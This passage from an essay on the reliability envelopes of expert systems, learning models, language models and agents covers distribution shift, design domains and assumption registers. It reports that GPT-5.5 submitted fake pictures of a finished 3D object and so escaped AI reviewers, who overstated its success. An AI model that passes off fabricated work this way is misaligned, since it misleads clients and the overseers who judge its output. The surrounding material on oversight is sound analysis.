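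Engineers can't close all such gaps in advance. Even 32 inputs with two values each produce more than four billion combinations. Compton and colleagues point out that most combinations may never occur, and that specialists' answers about patterns they have never seen become speculative.

The history of R1, later called XCON, gives some idea of how much repair a rule base needs. Digital Equipment Corporation used the system to check orders for its VAX computers and work out how the parts fitted together. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, it grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500. Roughly half of the added rules refined what the system already did. The rest responded to changes in the machines or the problem, with about 35 percent dealing with new types of computer and about 15 percent extending the task to jobs such as laying out cables. These counts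 don't measure how many errors each rule prevented, which may have been one or thousands.

Sometimes the problem disappears. Xerox engineers spent three months on a prototype that diagnosed faults in a troublesome computer disk, then had to set it aside for another three. By the time they came back, the company had replaced the disk with a simpler one that had a single circuit board, which technicians could just swap. The rules still held for the old disk, but they were no longer useful. Bobrow and colleagues note that rule bases of this kind often don't specify the limits of the knowledge in them.

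### A program that warns of unfamiliar cases

In 1996 Compton and colleagues tried to make a program flag cases for human help when they differed from those it had handled before. They used ripple-down rules, in which a specialist adds a rule only after the program has got a case wrong. The new rule applies only to cases that have followed the same sequence of earlier rules, so the program reaches each conclusion through a specific sequence of rules.

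For each route, the program records the values it has seen: a list for categories, and a minimum and maximum for numbers. If a new case has a value outside that record, the program adds a warning to its conclusion, and a specialist checks the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, the program adds the new value to the record. If it is wrong, the specialist writes a new rule, whose record starts with this one case.

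In the pump adviser, earlier cases that followed the route to "blocked intake" might have had intake pressures between 0.5 and 1.4 bar. A reading of 0.3 bar during a drought would set off a warning, but a reading of 0.6 bar would not.

The main test used 21,822 sets of thyroid results, each with 32 attributes and one of 60 possible classifications. Checking that many cases by hand would have taken too long, so a second program, built by machine learning, stood in for the specialist. The rule base started empty. When the simulated specialist corrected every error, the rule-based program had given no warning for 8 percent of its errors. This rose to 14 percent when the specialist corrected only flagged errors, which is closer to real use. The rule-based program was wrong on 2.8 percent of cases in that run, so unflagged errors made up only 0.4 percent of all cases. It also gave false warnings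 on about 15 percent of cases, so roughly one warning in seven pointed to a real error.

Compton and colleagues examined the 47 errors that the program had missed when every error was corrected. Nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly high value doesn't change the diagnosis, but several together may, and the program compared each value with its record separately. This weakness is clearer in noughts and crosses, where every square has held both an X and an O after a few games, so only a combination of values can be new. The program missed 28 percent of its errors in that game and 19 percent in a chess endgame.

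Recording combinations of attributes is the obvious remedy, but Compton and colleagues expected it to cause more needless warnings, because 32 attributes form 496 pairs and 4,960 triples. Needless warnings were already a nuisance when the system checked attributes one at a time. For example, a high level of the hormone TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet seen makes that diagnosis more certain, but it still triggered a warning. They proposed a second set of rules to cancel such warnings but had not yet tested it.

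In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules by hand with the same kind of warning. Every error triggered a warning, but so did about 40 percent of the cases that didn't need one. Checking only the cases with warnings is still less work than checking every case.

These results are good for such a simple method, but they are little evidence of how it would perform in a changing world. The researchers took the thyroid cases from a period when the data seemed stable, and shuffled them. The correct answers also came from an older expert system, so an "error" meant a disagreement with that system. The test shows how well warnings catch mistakes while a rule base is growing, but not what would happen if a laboratory changed its equipment, or if doctors revised a diagnosis while the readings stayed within their usual ranges.

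### How the statistics of a problem can change

Developers fit a learning system to past cases, so its envelope depends on how closely new cases resemble them. Let *x* be the readings from a pump and *y* the part that is really at fault. The chance of meeting a particular combination of the two is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) is how often those readings turn up, and P(*y* | *x*) is how often *y* is the right answer when they do. If *r*(*x*) is the share of cases with readings *x* that the program gets wrong, then

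expected error = Σ*x* P(*x*) *r*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible readings. The program always gives the same answer to the same readings, so *r*(*x*) can change only if P(*y* | *x*) does. The error can therefore rise because the mix of readings changes, because their meaning changes, or both.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose the adviser is wrong on 4 percent of plain cases, where one reading is off, and on 24 percent of mixed cases, where several are. In an ordinary winter one case in ten is mixed, so the error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 percent. After a long freeze half the cases are mixed and the error is 14 percent, which is over the company's limit of 10 percent. The error reaches that limit when 30 percent of cases are mixed. More examples will help if the adviser does badly on mixed cases because the records contained few of them,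 but not if the readings are ambiguous.

Label shift is a change in how often each fault occurs, while each fault still produces the same readings. If the joint probability of readings *x* and fault *y* is written as P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*), only P(*y*) changes. Suppose only impellers and seals fail, and the adviser misidentifies 2.5 percent of worn impellers and 20 percent of leaking seals. Among 1,000 faults, 800 used to be impellers and 200 seals, which gives 20 + 40 = 60 errors, or 6 percent. Then the company buys a bad batch of seals. Now 400 faults are impellers and 600 are seals, which gives 10 + 120 = 130 errors, or 13 percent. The answer "impeller" is also wrong nearly once in four times, up from about once in 20.

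Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the right answer for given readings. It can follow from label shift, as the seals show, so the categories overlap, but it can also happen when every fault is as common as before. Of 1,000 faults, say 200 are in pumps that vibrate while the bearing stays cool. The adviser names the impeller for all of them and is right 190 times. Another 200 are in pumps that vibrate with a hot bearing, and the bearing is worn. The company then switches to ceramic bearings, half of which stay cool even when worn. As a result, 100 bearing faults now look like impeller faults, and total errors rise from 60 to 160. A similar effect can occur without any change in the readings if head office stops counting a bent shaft as a bearing fault, which makes some previously right answers wrong.

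The drought is harder to classify. Let *z* be the reservoir level, which the adviser doesn't receive. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ*z* P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*)

Whether a company faces concept shift or covariate shift depends partly on what it measures. Suppose that when all three readings drop, the intake is blocked 95 percent of the time if the reservoir is full and 10 percent of the time if it is low. If 2 percent of such cases normally come from low reservoirs, "blocked intake" is right 93 percent of the time. If a drought raises that share to 80 percent, it is right 27 percent of the time. With only the adviser's five readings, this is concept shift. If the company added a reservoir gauge and fitted a new model that included its readings, the same drought would be covariate shift, because the relation between faults, readings and reservoir level did not change.

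### Two hospitals

Real events rarely change only one of these terms. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) used records from a Munich hospital to study models that predict which surgical patients will die. During the first wave of the pandemic, patients were older and sicker, and emergencies rose from 18 to 23 percent of admissions. The paper calls this covariate shift, but the death rate also rose, from 0.8 to 1.0 percent.

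Andonov and colleagues measured how often a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model built from decision trees and fitted to earlier patients, the score fell from 0.951 to 0.914 in a later wave. A stricter measure, which is lower when many of the patients a model flags survive, fell by about half. Only 22 patients died in that wave, so both figures are uncertain.

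The researchers also fitted new models with the first wave's patients included. In the months after the wave, the new tree model scored about a third as high as the old one on the stricter measure. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, when a change may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it, because first-wave patients made up only 2 percent of the new training data. An updated neural network also did much worse than its predecessor on data held back from its own training period, so something else, such as how the researchers tuned the models, may have caused part of the drop.

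Slower change can also make a model less reliable. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, 2022) fitted models to intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients from later years. By 2017 to 2019, the score for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had dropped by 0.09 on the same ranking measure. In a group of 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model would miss about one more case. Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up better. The hospital, the years and the type of model were the same for all these predictions, so a model's age alone isn't enough to tell whether it is still inside its envelope.

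Guo and colleagues also tried training methods designed to find relations that stay the same from one period to the next. Overall, these methods did no better than ordinary training on the same years, although they should have produced models that last longer.

### Shortcuts and tied test scores

A shortcut feature, such as the sunshine in the Dreyfuses' story about the tanks, accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a dependable sign of it. Suppose the water company's oldest pumps were at its hill stations, where intake pressure is always low, and 95 percent of the faults there were worn impellers. A model can then do well by diagnosing a worn impeller whenever intake pressure is low.

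Now suppose a second model has learned the pattern that a worn impeller produces in flow and current, and is also right 95 percent of the time at the hill stations. If the two models do equally well elsewhere, they will score the same on old records. Then the company installs new pumps in the hills, and worn impellers fall to 30 percent of faults there. The first model is now wrong 70 percent of the time at those stations, while the second is still wrong only 5 percent of the time. Testing on the old records couldn't distinguish the two models because the records contained hardly any faults with low pressure but no worn impeller.

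Holding back more of the same records for testing doesn't help. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, states that a measurement is valid only if the training data represent the conditions of use. It also notes that developers can get data on events that haven't happened yet only by simulating them.

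The Munich models may show this in practice. On patients from before the pandemic, the tree model scored 0.951 on the ranking measure and the neural network 0.942. After the second wave, they scored 0.944 and 0.899. The margins of error overlap, so chance may explain the gap, but a hospital choosing between the models on their pre-pandemic scores would have had little warning of it.

Computer vision supplied many of the older examples. Cummings (2021) explains in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that these systems typically relied on edges, the lines where light meets dark. Edges help a system find lane markings until snow covers part of them. In one experiment, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a program read it as a speed limit sign. Engineers usually responded by collecting more examples. Cummings compared this to plugging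 a dyke with a finger, because every new sensor or condition requires more examples.

### General-purpose language models

The pump adviser's developers know which pumps its training records came from, but nobody can draw up a comparable list for a general-purpose language model, which accepts any text and is used for a new problem with almost every request. Each use has its own problem definition and therefore its own reliability envelope.

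These envelopes can be very uneven. henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. If the limit were one failure in ten, the model would be well inside its envelope for the mathematics and far outside it for the freelance work.

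Most people would expect the model to do better on the freelance projects than on the Tier 4 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each drawing on several weeks of research in their own field. The freelance projects include architectural drawings, animations and audio editing, and a professional had already completed each one. A manager who judged the model as she would a job applicant would see its Tier 4 score and assume that the freelance work must be easy for it.

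The two tests also require different kinds of output. A Tier 4 problem has one answer that a computer can check. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Remote Labor Index, explains that human reviewers compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index's 240 projects involve 72 file types, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. A model may do most of a job well and still fail because one file is unusable.

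Scores vary widely even within mathematics. Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes these as significant problems that no human had solved as of August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language where a computer checks every step. Failure there does little harm because the checker rejects a bad proof, but a freelance client has no such checker.

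The reliability envelope also depends on the model's settings and the software around it. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and 99.9 percent in another. The difference came from the software that connected the model to the test. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 did worse on a coding test at its highest effort setting than at the cheaper setting just below it. A company that changes the software or settings after measuring a model has to measure it again.

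People also have to measure reliability again when the model changes, because a task that was outside the envelope a year ago may well be inside it now. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent in July 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score was 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026.

### Predicting which tasks a model will get right

The unevenness would matter much less if people could tell beforehand which tasks a model would get right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024), an early study of this question, compared several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models, but the larger models had no region of easy questions where they made no errors or where people could reliably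 spot the errors they made. They also declined to answer less often than earlier models and more often gave plausible wrong answers. The models tested are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but whether a model has such a safe region is still a good question.

Much of the same group extended this work in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of particular abilities and kinds of knowledge, then fitted a program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would succeed. This program predicted success better than programs that used the questions' wording, especially on new kinds of task. So a model's successes do follow a pattern, but a single scale of difficulty doesn't capture it.

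The time a task takes a person is a cruder predictor of how hard it will be for a model. In programming, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, but 新智元 reports that this relation did not hold on the Remote Labor Index, which covers 23 fields of work. A project manager who has found models reliable on short coding tasks would be wrong to assume the same of short graphic design tasks.

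Overall rankings have the same weakness. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the whole index and in mathematics, but lower in software engineering. Epoch also gave models some of its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. It adds that benchmarks can overstate how well a model will do at work because designers often measure progress against earlier models rather than against people and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,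 2026) describes a later round with six models, including the two at the top of the index, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A model used to judge other models' work can also leave its reliability envelope. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tested whether AI reviewers could replace the expensive human ones. It calibrated the AI reviewers on work by older models, then applied them to work by newer ones. They ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, because the newer models' failures were harder to see. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of the finished object, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting the geometry.

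The table compares the kinds of system. It lists Compton and colleagues' program separately because the program's warnings change what a user can see.

| Kind of system | What bounds the envelope | What failure looks like | Does the system give any sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | The terms and rules its authors wrote down, and the conditions they left out | A normal conclusion from a rule that doesn't fit the case, or no conclusion at all | Only if it rejects an input or reports that no rule applies |
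| Expert system with Compton and colleagues' warnings | The same terms, rules and omissions | Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination | For 72 to 92 percent of errors in tests with a simulated specialist, along with many needless warnings |
| Narrow learning system | How closely today's cases, and their right answers, resemble the training data | Answers in the usual form that are wrong more often | Usually none in a single answer, unless developers add a monitor |
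| General-purpose language model | The kind of task, the model version, and the software and settings around it | Anything from a proof that doesn't check to polished work with a hidden fault | Sometimes the model says it is unsure, but often only a skilled inspection reveals the fault |

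## Writing down the problem and the envelope so that they can be checked

Most systems show little sign that they have left their envelope, so the judge has to look for changes in the world around them. To recognise a change, she needs to know what things were like before. Suppose a new dispatcher joins the water company three years after it introduced the pump adviser, when managers already use the part the adviser names to decide which job comes first. Unless someone wrote down that the part name was meant only for loading the van, the dispatcher can't tell that its use has changed.

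RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to failed assumptions that leaders hadn't anticipated or had "forgotten" they were making. A written record guards against forgetting, but only if it reaches the people who decide. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and NASA assumed that if one failed the other would hold. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) reports that engineers disproved this many years before the 1986 Challenger disaster, but nobody entered the result in the database that NASA used for the launch decision.

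### The operational design domain

Automated driving has a detailed method for writing down the conditions a system can handle. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International (2021), defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions it is specifically designed to work in. These can include the weather, the place, the time of day, the traffic and the type of road. For example, a vehicle might be designed to drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

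The design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, whereas the reliability envelope depends on how often the system errs. If a car makes too many mistakes in fog, fog is outside its envelope even if the manufacturer included it in the design domain.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for writing such lists, sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather, airborne particles, the light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard divides each group into finer attributes. For example, weather includes rainfall.

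A developer who lists a broad attribute must make sure the vehicle can handle everything under it. "Rain" means all rain, so a vehicle that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Similarly, a listed zone includes everything inside it that the developer hasn't excluded. Careless wording is risky because leaving out a detail broadens the claim.

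Limits can depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 kilometres an hour when it is dry but only 40 when it rains. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain. ISO wants every limit to be measurable, so the pump adviser's limits could include "reservoir at least half full" but not "normal weather".

### Noticing that a vehicle has left its domain

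ISO distinguishes the design domain from the target domain (the conditions where people plan to use the vehicle) and the current domain (the conditions around it right now). Comparing the design and target domains before deployment shows what the vehicle can't handle in the planned location. During a trip, the vehicle compares the design domain with the current one, though in trials a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead.

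The vehicle should detect an approaching boundary early enough to respond. It can prompt a person to take over, switch to a more limited way of driving, or reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, a person has to be ready to take over, while a level 4 vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help.

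A brief change in conditions needn't count as leaving the envelope. SAE International describes a level 3 system that requires clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines have faded, the system relies on its map and the car ahead. When the lines fade again for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

In this arrangement the system does part of the reliability check itself, but it can check only the conditions it senses. ISO explains why monitoring is necessary but doesn't set requirements for how to monitor each attribute. A vehicle could have a well-written limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour but a poor rain sensor.

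### Validating the domain and leaving a margin

Writing a boundary down doesn't show that it is in the right place. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call the validation of design domains "very challenging and an open research question". One difficulty is the number of combinations, since a system that works in rain and in the dark may still fail when it is both raining and dark. Another is that nobody can test an attribute that the description of the domain leaves out. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, report that a panel of vehicle and robotics experts thought it infeasible to list every scenario in advance. The panel recommended combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, scenario tests and data from real use, with fallbacks for when the system fails.

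Larwood and colleagues suggest two remedies, using the example of a hypothetical program that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The program could warn the controller when it nears the edge of its domain, though they admit this may be hard to detect. Or its developers could extend the domain beyond the conditions they expect, to leave a safety margin.

A user can also get a margin by stopping early. Suppose tests suggest that the pump adviser's error reaches the company's limit of 10 percent when a reservoir is 40 percent full. The company could stop using the adviser at 50 percent. This allows for some error in the estimate of 40 and, if the level falls by two points a week, gives the company five weeks to arrange extra fitters. But dispatchers would lose the adviser in weeks when it would probably have worked. Similarly, under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles,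 developers may need to restrict the defined operating conditions further if they can't show that a vehicle is safe enough under them.

Margins help only with conditions on the list. If a burst main lets air into the pipes while the reservoir is full, stopping at 50 percent instead of 40 makes no difference.

### Assumption-based planning

A design domain covers the conditions of use but not the purpose, so it can't record the whole problem definition. Assumption-based planning is a broader method that James Dewar and others at RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners had been preparing for the most likely future, but suddenly no single future seemed very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead starts from an existing plan and identifies what has to stay true for it to make sense.

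They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to them. For instance, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but this wasn't an important assumption because its plan would have been the same without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because the plan depended on them.

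In a test on an Army doctrine, Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions. Fifteen were stated in the documents, and the researchers inferred the other eight from the text and from talking to the doctrine's authors. Of the examples they print, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important. This is only one doctrine, but it suggests that copying assumptions out of a system's manual won't be enough.

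The next step is to mark the assumptions that could plausibly fail within a set period, since any assumption could fail given enough time. Planners should consider what could happen, even if they don't expect it. Leveson, a safety engineer who adapted the method to prevent accidents, also avoids estimates of likelihood because she considers them unreliable. She notes that Boeing had assumed one battery event in 10 million flight hours for its 787 airliner, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

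Each vulnerable assumption then gets at least one signpost, an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. In the 1980s, the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform that would pay off only if gas prices held. Prices could collapse if Western Europe dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas, so Shell's planners worked out what Soviet reform would look like and who might lead it, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The story, which Dewar and colleagues take from a book by Peter Schwartz, shows how specific a signpost can be, but one success told afterwards is weak evidence of how often signposts work.

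Finally, planners choose shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action tries to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. The water company could shape its managers' behaviour by printing "for loading the van only" beside the named part. It could hedge against a drought by making sure enough fitters can still diagnose a pump without the adviser.

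Leveson turns this into a record of the assumption behind each warning sign, how and when to check the assumption, and what to do if it has failed. Someone also needs to be responsible for collecting the data. Her example is the 2002 collision of two airliners over Überlingen, Germany. The designers of the cockpit collision-warning system had assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey it even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise. For a long time, one airline had not been doing so, and apparently either nobody was assigned to check or whoever was assigned didn't do it.

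Most of the evidence for the method is of this kind. Investigators find broken assumptions after accidents because they look for them, and nobody knows how many similar assumptions fail without a crash. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works. They asked instead whether planners found it useful, and judged it a success by that standard.

### A register for the pump adviser

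The assumption register below applies these ideas to the pump adviser. The first three rows cover the problem definition and the rest cover the envelope. All the details are invented.

| What must stay true | Signpost | Who or what watches | Owner | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers use the named part only to load the van | Someone cites the part when deciding which job comes first | Person | Operations manager | Stop the new use and rank jobs separately |
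| A match with the fitter's finding is a good result, and one error in ten is acceptable | A new contract or complaint makes some errors much more costly | Person | Head of maintenance | Set a new limit and measure again |
| The adviser handles only listed models of drinking-water pump | An order for an unlisted model, or talks about buying another network | Purchasing software for orders, a person for talks | Purchasing manager | Send a fitter to diagnose the new pumps |
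| Reservoirs are high enough to keep air out of the pumps | A reservoir falls below 50 percent | Instrument | Duty engineer | Suspend the adviser for pumps on that reservoir |
| Demand for water is within the usual range | Flow through a district rises above its usual maximum | Instrument | Duty engineer | Suspend the adviser there until flow settles |
| The sensors are accurate | A reading freezes, or two gauges on one pump disagree | Instrument | Instrument technician | Ignore the adviser for that pump until someone repairs the sensor |
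| Replacement parts behave like those in the repair records | A supplier announces a new material or design | Person | Stores manager | Have a fitter check every diagnosis on pumps with the new part |
| Fitters record what they find when they open a pump | Spot checks find reports copied from the adviser's answer | Person | Fitters' supervisor | Leave those reports out of the error count and retrain the fitters |

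An instrument can monitor a row if the signpost is something that equipment already measures, so nobody needs to watch the reservoirs all night. But pump gauges don't show what a manager does with the name on the screen, or how a new contract changes the consequences of a wrong answer.

Signposts about people's behaviour also tend to be less clear. A reservoir is either below 50 percent or not, but when one manager mentions a worn seal while planning the day's jobs, the company may not have changed how it uses the adviser. Dewar and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One peacekeeping mission wouldn't be enough to show this, and even several might not be. They treated each mission as evidence and left the number needed to judgement. The water company could decide beforehand to hold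 a meeting after two mentions in a month, which would at least stop people from explaining away each one separately.

The last row affects all the others, because the company learns the adviser's error rate from the fitters' reports. If fitters copied the adviser's answers, the measured error would fall to zero no matter how bad the answers were.

The register also needs protection from people who find its limits inconvenient. Before gas escaped from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, staff had switched off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous chemical cool. They then raised the temperature that would trigger the alarm, so it could no longer give early warning. At the water company, a duty engineer who is tired of phoning fitters could do much the same by lowering the reservoir limit to 30 percent. A simple precaution is to require a written reason and a second signature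 for any change to a signpost. Bhopal also shows why the register needs its last column. According to Leveson, an audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident, and the company never fixed them.

### Boundaries for general-purpose models and agents

The developers of the pump adviser could have filled in most of this register, because they knew which pumps it was for. But the maker of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to diagnose pumps or write contracts. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, therefore has to define the boundary for each task, whatever the law requires the maker to document.

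This matters even more for agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and use tools such as databases or email to carry them out. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for validating agents that help develop drugs. The framework begins with a statement of the users, the objectives, the data the agent may use and the decisions it will influence. The statement also lists prohibited actions, when the agent must refer to a person, and the deployer's assumptions about human oversight. Much of this defines the problem, but an agent's problem definition has to cover its actions as well as its answers.

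Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish an agent's nominal autonomy, which is what its assigned workflow permits, from its effective autonomy, which is what it could plausibly do through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. Suppose the water company replaces the pump adviser with an agent that reads repair records and recommends a part. The company tells it never to order anything, but its account in the purchasing system can place orders. Its effective autonomy therefore includes spending money, even though its nominal autonomy covers only giving advice. Removing the account's permission to place orders would enforce this limit much more firmly than the instruction does.

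The framework bases its risk score on effective autonomy:

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(consequence)

Here *A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. Each *M* is a multiplier that starts at 1 and rises when actions are harder to undo, when the agent's working is harder to follow, or when more is at stake. In drug development the last multiplier represents harm to patients, but other fields can substitute other harms. An agent that can only recommend parts might score 5 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 6.25, a moderate risk. If it can also place orders, which are harder to undo, the score might be 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.9, a high risk that calls for more testing and closer monitoring. Burugupalli and colleagues describe their multipliers as illustrative, so the score helps rank uses but doesn't measure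 the chance of harm.

They also specify when to repeat the validation. One of their examples is an agent that analyses medical data but can't change the source data. The deployer should reconsider the agent's classification if it gains permission to write data, starts to trigger other work or begins to influence which patients can join a trial. These events are signposts, and software can detect changes in permissions. For a general-purpose model, the register also needs a row for the model's version, since the maker may replace that version.

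Checking the final answer won't reveal every breach of the boundary. For example, when an agent ranks hospitals for a trial, one component may retrieve the right data but fail to pass on how many patients each hospital can currently take, and the ranking will still look plausible. The framework therefore has deployers log the agent's sources, tool calls and hand-offs so that a reviewer can trace how it reached its answer.

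The framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 specialists, and Burugupalli and colleagues demonstrate it on four uses. They didn't test whether organisations that adopt it have fewer failures.

Even a carefully drawn boundary can become too narrow. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that systems often fail because their designers considered the machine and its immediate users but overlooked the wider organisation. They expect AI to make this worse, because a system that handles ordinary language can become part of people's work in ways nobody planned. Staff at the water company might start asking the pump agent how much chlorine to add to a tank. The agent could answer without any new permission, so the company would have to notice the new task in its logs.

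### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A register's main weakness is that it contains only what someone thought of. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, and ISO accepts that in practice no design domain will cover everything a vehicle may meet. A register written by the designers will also tend to share the blind spots that Denning described. For example, the eight rows for the pump adviser don't mention burst mains.

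The most obvious remedy is to learn from surprises. When a fitter finds a healthy intake after the adviser reported a blocked one, the company can look for the row that should have given a warning, and add one if there is none. It should do the same for near misses, such as a wrong diagnosis that caused no delay because the van happened to carry the right part. Near misses do less harm than accidents and reveal some of the same faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend detecting them even for systems whose failure would be intolerable, where people cannot wait for a failure to learn from it.

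Leveson points out that incident reports can reveal only events that have already happened, and that people who analyse them usually stop at a simple chain of failures. An analyst might blame a wrong diagnosis on air in the pipe without asking why nobody had told the dispatcher about the burst main. Learning from incidents also requires someone to act. A smaller accident had killed one person at Bhopal the year before the disaster, and the company did nothing about the hazard.

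Planners can find assumptions before they fail by asking people who think differently. For the Army study, Dewar and colleagues told a group of experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to guess the Army's new role. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, and the researchers then matched these with the assumptions in the plan. Sixteen people started and 14 finished, all of them at RAND, so the exercise had its own blind spots. The water company could try something similar by asking a fitter from another region to imagine returning after five years away. She might well ask about burst mains before she trusted the adviser.

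Leveson's hazard analysis is more systematic. It starts from the harms to avoid and examines how people, machines and organisations are supposed to prevent them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These findings are evidence that the analysis adds hazards to a register, but they don't show how many it still misses.

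Each remedy makes the register longer, and a long register is hard to use. According to Leveson, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Dewar and colleagues say 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, but they warn against dropping whatever seems unlikely early on. Cold War planners, for example, might well have crossed out the possibility that the Soviet threat to Europe would disappear.

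## Judging whether the problem has changed

The fitters' findings show how often the pump adviser is wrong, but not whether the company still needs the name of a part. Checking whether the problem has changed is therefore much harder to automate than checking whether the adviser is still reliable.

### Setting a problem and solving it

Schön (1984), in *The Reflective Practitioner*, a study of how professionals think, distinguished between solving a problem and setting one. People solve a problem by choosing the best means to an agreed end. They set a problem by deciding what the decision is, which ends matter and which means they may use. For example, planners considering a new road start with a confusing mix of geographical, financial and political issues. Once they have decided which road to build, engineers can apply standard techniques. But if the road unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood,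 the planners have to set the problem again, because better engineering can't resolve it.

Schön thought technique alone couldn't set a problem, because applying a technique requires agreed ends. When people want conflicting things, they first have to settle what to pay attention to and what would count as an improvement. A problem can also change after someone has set it. In another of his examples, a nutritionist's programme in a rural Central American community fails because the situation is no longer the one she planned for.

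Developers of learning systems often define the problem around the data they already have. *Measurement as Bricolage* reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who rarely began with a concept and then collected data to measure it. They tried one target after another, and might swap a target that proved hard to predict for an easier one. They weighed validity against predictability, simplicity, cost and whether the target would work in other settings. The resulting problem definition may therefore be a compromise, and anyone judging whether the problem has changed needs to know what the developers gave up. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that putting a problem into numbers can clarify some goals while pushing others aside. It recommends that developers discuss goals and risks with the people concerned before looking at any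 data.

### The error of the third kind

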